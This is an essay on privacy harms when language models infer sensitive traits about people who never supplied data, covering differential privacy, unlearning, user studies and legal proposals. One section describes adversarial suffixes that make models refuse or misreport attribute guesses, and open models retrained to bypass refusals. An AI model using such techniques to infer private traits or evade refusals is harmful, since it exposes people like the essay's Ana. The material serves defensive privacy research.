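Differential privacy helps Ana most when only one page exposes her. Suppose only Dora's blog post states the diagnosis, and the developer counts each page as a record. The trained model is then almost as unlikely to reveal the diagnosis as a model trained without the post. If 20 sites have copied the post, the combined limit is 10, which means the model could be up to about 22,000 times as likely to reveal the diagnosis, so the guarantee is almost worthless. To protect Ana properly, the developer would have to find every page about her and treat them all as one record.

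In a standard example of what differential privacy permits, a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that reads it raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study costs him money, but it can still satisfy differential privacy because it would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Differential privacy similarly lets a model learn which medicines people with epilepsy take and apply that pattern to a group chat that mentions Ana's prescription. An ε low enough to prevent this would also stop the model from learning much about medicine.

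### Correlated data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether differential privacy's guarantee still holds when people's data are correlated, as friends' and relatives' data often are. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2018), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between causation and association. In their example, a database holds Ada's report of whether she has a genetic condition, along with the status of her son, Byron. If Ada changes only what she reports, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely her data and Byron's are correlated. But if her actual status were different, Byron's might be too, so two records could change and the limit would be e^(2ε). If her status affected everyone's, the limit would be e^(nε), where n is the number of records.

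Differential privacy limits the effects of supplying a record, even when people's data are not independent, but it doesn't limit what an observer can learn about someone from other people's records. Ada can rely on the guarantee when she decides whether to take part, because supplying her record will make little difference to her. Ana has no record in the database, so the guarantee holds for her automatically but gives her no protection. Tschantz and colleagues add that participants might collectively decide to block a query that could lead to worrying inferences. That could help Ana if the participants considered her interests.

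The causal reading doesn't settle every case. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, examines alternative definitions of privacy that assume an attacker knows only part of the data. It describes a database in which every record appears three times, and a program that corrects any altered copy to match the other two and then publishes everything. Changing one copy never changes the output, so the program passes a causal test while revealing the whole database. (Ordinary differential privacy would rule the program out, because its limit must also hold for databases without copies.)

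For patients with correlated diagnoses, the thesis suggests either protecting several patients' records together or treating as private only what one diagnosis adds to what can be inferred from the others. The second option would do little to protect Ana, since a guess based entirely on her friends would then count as revealing nothing private about her.

### Removing facts from corpora and models

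A curator can remove names from a corpus, but many clues remain. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Microsoft software masked identifying details in invented users' comments. GPT-4 still inferred 56% of the users' personal attributes correctly. GPT-4o, a related model, got 71% right from the unmasked comments.

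Removing statements about relationships from the training data would go further, because it would make it harder for a model to connect the posts of Ana's friends to her. But it would also delete much of what people write about their own lives. And anyone could later supply the connection by giving the model ten people's posts and explaining that they are Ana's closest friends.

After training, a developer can try to delete a fact from the model itself, which researchers call unlearning. But the model may still be able to infer the fact from others it retains. For example, if a developer deletes the statement that Peter and Carl are twins, the model could infer it from the facts that they have the same parents and the same date of birth. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a real case in which unlearning made a model much less certain that Bridgewater Township, an American town, was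 in Somerset County, raising its uncertainty score from 0.59 to 1.48. But the model still had the facts that Bridgewater bordered Bernardsville and that Bernardsville was in Somerset County, which together make the deleted fact likely.

Family ties are a natural test for this problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a set of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. An unlearning method succeeds only if nobody can deduce the deleted relationship from what remains. The test also measures how many unrelated facts the method damages. More recent methods, such as the one in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), work backwards from a fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

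In Ana's case, some of those supporting facts would be about her friends, so making her religion impossible to infer could mean deleting the religions of people who were happy to state theirs. The inference also depends on general knowledge, which is harder to remove. *GONE* (2026) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and found commonsense relations much harder to delete than specific facts. One method did delete commonsense relations, but it also badly damaged the model's answers to other questions about concepts. A developer who deleted the link between a medicine and epilepsy would make the model worse at helping patients who take that medicine.

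### Edited posts and refusals

A friend can also change a post before publishing it. Yan and colleagues' method has two parts. The first uses one language model to find the words that contribute most to a guess and another to spell out the reasoning an attacker might follow, then rewrites the post to disrupt that reasoning. The second adds a suffix, a string of text found by trial and error, that makes a model refuse to guess. Finding a suffix requires access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers used it only on open models. The table shows how often four models inferred invented users' attributes correctly:

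| Model making the guesses | Original text | Edited text | Edited text with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a small distilled version) | 49.7% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 28.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 33.9% | Not tested |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would be right about 13% of the time, and could presumably also delete the suffix. Editing alone worked much better for some attributes than others. On Llama 2 13B, it cut correct guesses about location from 74% to 7%, but correct guesses about income only from 51% to 41%. All the models in the table are also well behind current ones.

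One model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so Yan and colleagues used a suffix that pushed it towards a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. This might suit a person hiding her own income, but if a friend did it to a post about Ana, a lender could come to believe something false about her. The tests used only people's own writing, and Ana's friends may not know which trait to hide.

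Developers could train models to decline guesses about private traits, which would help Ana without any effort from her friends. At present, according to Yan and colleagues, such requests look harmless and don't trigger models' usual refusals. Developers would also need to take some care to distinguish an employer asking whether Ana is ill from a friend asking how to help her after a seizure. Refusing to name a trait isn't enough either, because the InferPriv tests showed that an assistant's replies can still reveal it. And an employer can avoid refusals by using an open model that someone has retrained to answer everything.

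Some related training can keep statistics about a group confidential. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes adjusting a finished model so that its outputs no longer reveal, for example, what share of a hospital's patients had a certain disease. This doesn't stop anyone from guessing one person's illness. According to the paper, the technique could also hide demographic biases, which an auditor would want to find.

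### Which inferences do people accept?

Refusing to make any personal inferences would go further than most users seem to want. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own conversations. They judged 77% accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort of 1.7.

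Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, whereas advertisers were not part of that exchange. Ana is not part of it either. An inference about a user's relationships is often partly about someone else, but Monteiro and colleagues asked only the users. They had 18 participants, most of them very familiar with AI, so the averages are rough even for users.

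The researchers recommend letting people see the evidence behind an inference, correct the inference, restrict who receives it or have it expire. These are good controls for account holders, but Ana has no account. She needs a rule that binds whoever makes or uses an inference about her, whether or not she knows about it.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose such a rule for "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invaded privacy or damaged someone's reputation, or if it was hard to verify and fed into an important decision. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain three things:

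- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

Suppose an employer wants to screen 10,000 job applicants for epilepsy using their friends' posts. If 1% have epilepsy, and the software detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 80 people correctly and 495 wrongly. Only about 14% of the flagged applicants would have epilepsy, so the employer would fail the reliability requirement. Better software might pass it, but the employer would still have to explain why friends' posts were an acceptable way to learn about an applicant's health. Using them would be hard to justify, because the employer can openly ask for a medical check if the job really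 requires one.

This right would help Ana because it applies to the inference, whatever data went into it. It also avoids the veto that Carl wanted over Peter, since Wachter and Mittelstadt say they don't mean to give people rights over other people's data. Dora could keep writing about her life, but an employer who used her posts to assess Ana would have to justify it.

Under Mühlhoff's stricter standard, even an accurate and well-justified prediction can violate what he calls predictive privacy. He would extend data protection law to derived information and anonymous data, and restrict consent to cases where the consequences fall only on the person consenting. Taken literally, that limit would prevent people from consenting to share almost any data for training, because almost any record can help a model make predictions about others.

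Consent could still matter when someone applies a model to a particular person. Mühlhoff suggests that this person should have to agree before an organisation collects the data for the prediction. That would give Ana a say when the inference affects her. But applicants who need a job or a flat may feel unable to refuse, as Mühlhoff points out in later work with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. For decisions like these, banning such predictions would protect applicants better than requiring their consent.

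### Limits on what models are for

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, want to keep harmful models from reaching those who would misuse them. They imagine a hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings so that researchers can train a model to detect depression. An insurer later obtains the model and uses it on people who call its hotline. The callers' voices were never in the training data, and the patients thought they were helping medicine. According to heise online's *AI models*, one company already offers similar software, which is supposed to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

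Under one proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who reused a dataset, even an anonymised one, would have to trace its original purpose. Developers would assess possible misuses in advance, including unintended ones, and register models with high-risk secondary uses in a public database. A regulator could require hosted access for a risky model, so that approved users could query it but never receive a copy.

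These limits suit the hospital's model better than a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot's stated purpose might be to help users with almost anything, which would rule out very few uses. The web pages it was trained on also have no shared purpose. If Dora wrote a post to tell her friends about her week, a strict reading of the limits would forbid training any commercial model on it. For general-purpose models, it would probably be more practical to list prohibited uses, such as guessing an applicant's health, and make the companies that deploy the models enforce the list.

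A legislature could forbid employers, lenders and insurers to base decisions on inferred health, religion or sexual orientation, whatever the purpose of the model that made the inference. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is a precedent. It generally bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information, including relatives' medical histories, against people. It therefore protects people who have never taken a genetic test, although it doesn't cover life insurance.

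Such a ban passes the test for Ana better than any of the technical measures, because it applies whether the employer learned about her epilepsy from a memorised blog post, a group chat or a guess based on ten friends. It doesn't cover a curious neighbour who asks a chatbot the same question, so refusals would still be useful.

### Enforcement, research and free expression

Rules on use are hard to enforce because a rejected applicant rarely knows what the software inferred. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that an insurer could build a predicted psychiatric condition into a larger risk model without displaying or storing it. A ban would have to cover such hidden steps, and regulators would need to be able to inspect the whole system. They could also test it from outside by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in what their friends post. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture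 of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) proposes compulsory audits of what sensitive traits a model can infer from ordinary interactions. An audit would show what a model could infer, but regulators would still have to check how a lender used it.

Open models are a particular problem because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose binding everyone who reuses an open model to the model's stated purpose. That might deter a large insurer, which has a lot to lose, but a small firm could ignore the rule for years.

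The same inference can also benefit people. Mühlhoff mentions Facebook's announcement that it could recognise suicidal users from their posts. A prediction like that might bring someone help, or it might count against them when they apply for insurance. Banning the prediction would prevent both outcomes, so it makes more sense to restrict its use by insurers and let clinicians use it under supervision.

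Purpose limits could hold back medical research if regulators read them narrowly. If the hospital's voice model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, a permitted purpose of "research on depression" might not cover the new use, though "medical care" would. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits help research in the long run, because people are more willing to volunteer data if it won't end up with an insurer. They cite reports that UK Biobank, a large health research database, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies. Their argument is plausible, but it works best if a regulator can approve new medical uses quickly.

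Freedom of expression is a stronger objection to limits on drawing inferences than to limits on using them. A journalist might notice from relatives' holiday photographs that an official lives far beyond a public salary. The inference is intrusive and the official would not agree to it, but the public may need to know. A rule that stops a lender from considering the same photographs restricts no one's speech. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against free expression, the freedom to run a business and trade secrets. Trade secrets deserve the least weight, since a company could show its methods to a regulator in confidence.

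### What groups can still decide

These rules all depend on contested choices about how small ε should be, which inferences count as high-risk and which medical uses to allow. Those choices affect people who supplied no data as much as those who did, so companies shouldn't make them alone. Wachter and Mittelstadt likewise want people outside the company to help judge whether an inference does more harm than good.

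A randomly selected assembly that included non-users could recommend these limits to a legislature or regulator. Its members would need good technical advice, especially on ε. Most people could not say whether ε should be 0.5 or 5, but they could say whether they minded a model repeating something that only one blog had mentioned.

Organised groups could also supervise how companies use models. Mühlhoff proposes collective rights that would let affected groups demand information about a predictive model, and have it corrected or deleted if it discriminated. A patients' association could use such a right to investigate the software that screens job applicants by voice. The association could also have seats on the board that decides who gets hosted access to the hospital's model. The board would also need members from outside the association, because some patients might want a use that the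 association opposed.

The law should let these bodies add protections but not waive the basic ones. If the board approves an epilepsy study, the researchers may run that study under the board's conditions. A lender that later gets hold of the model can't rely on that approval, and Ana can still challenge a loan decision based on the model's prediction about her.
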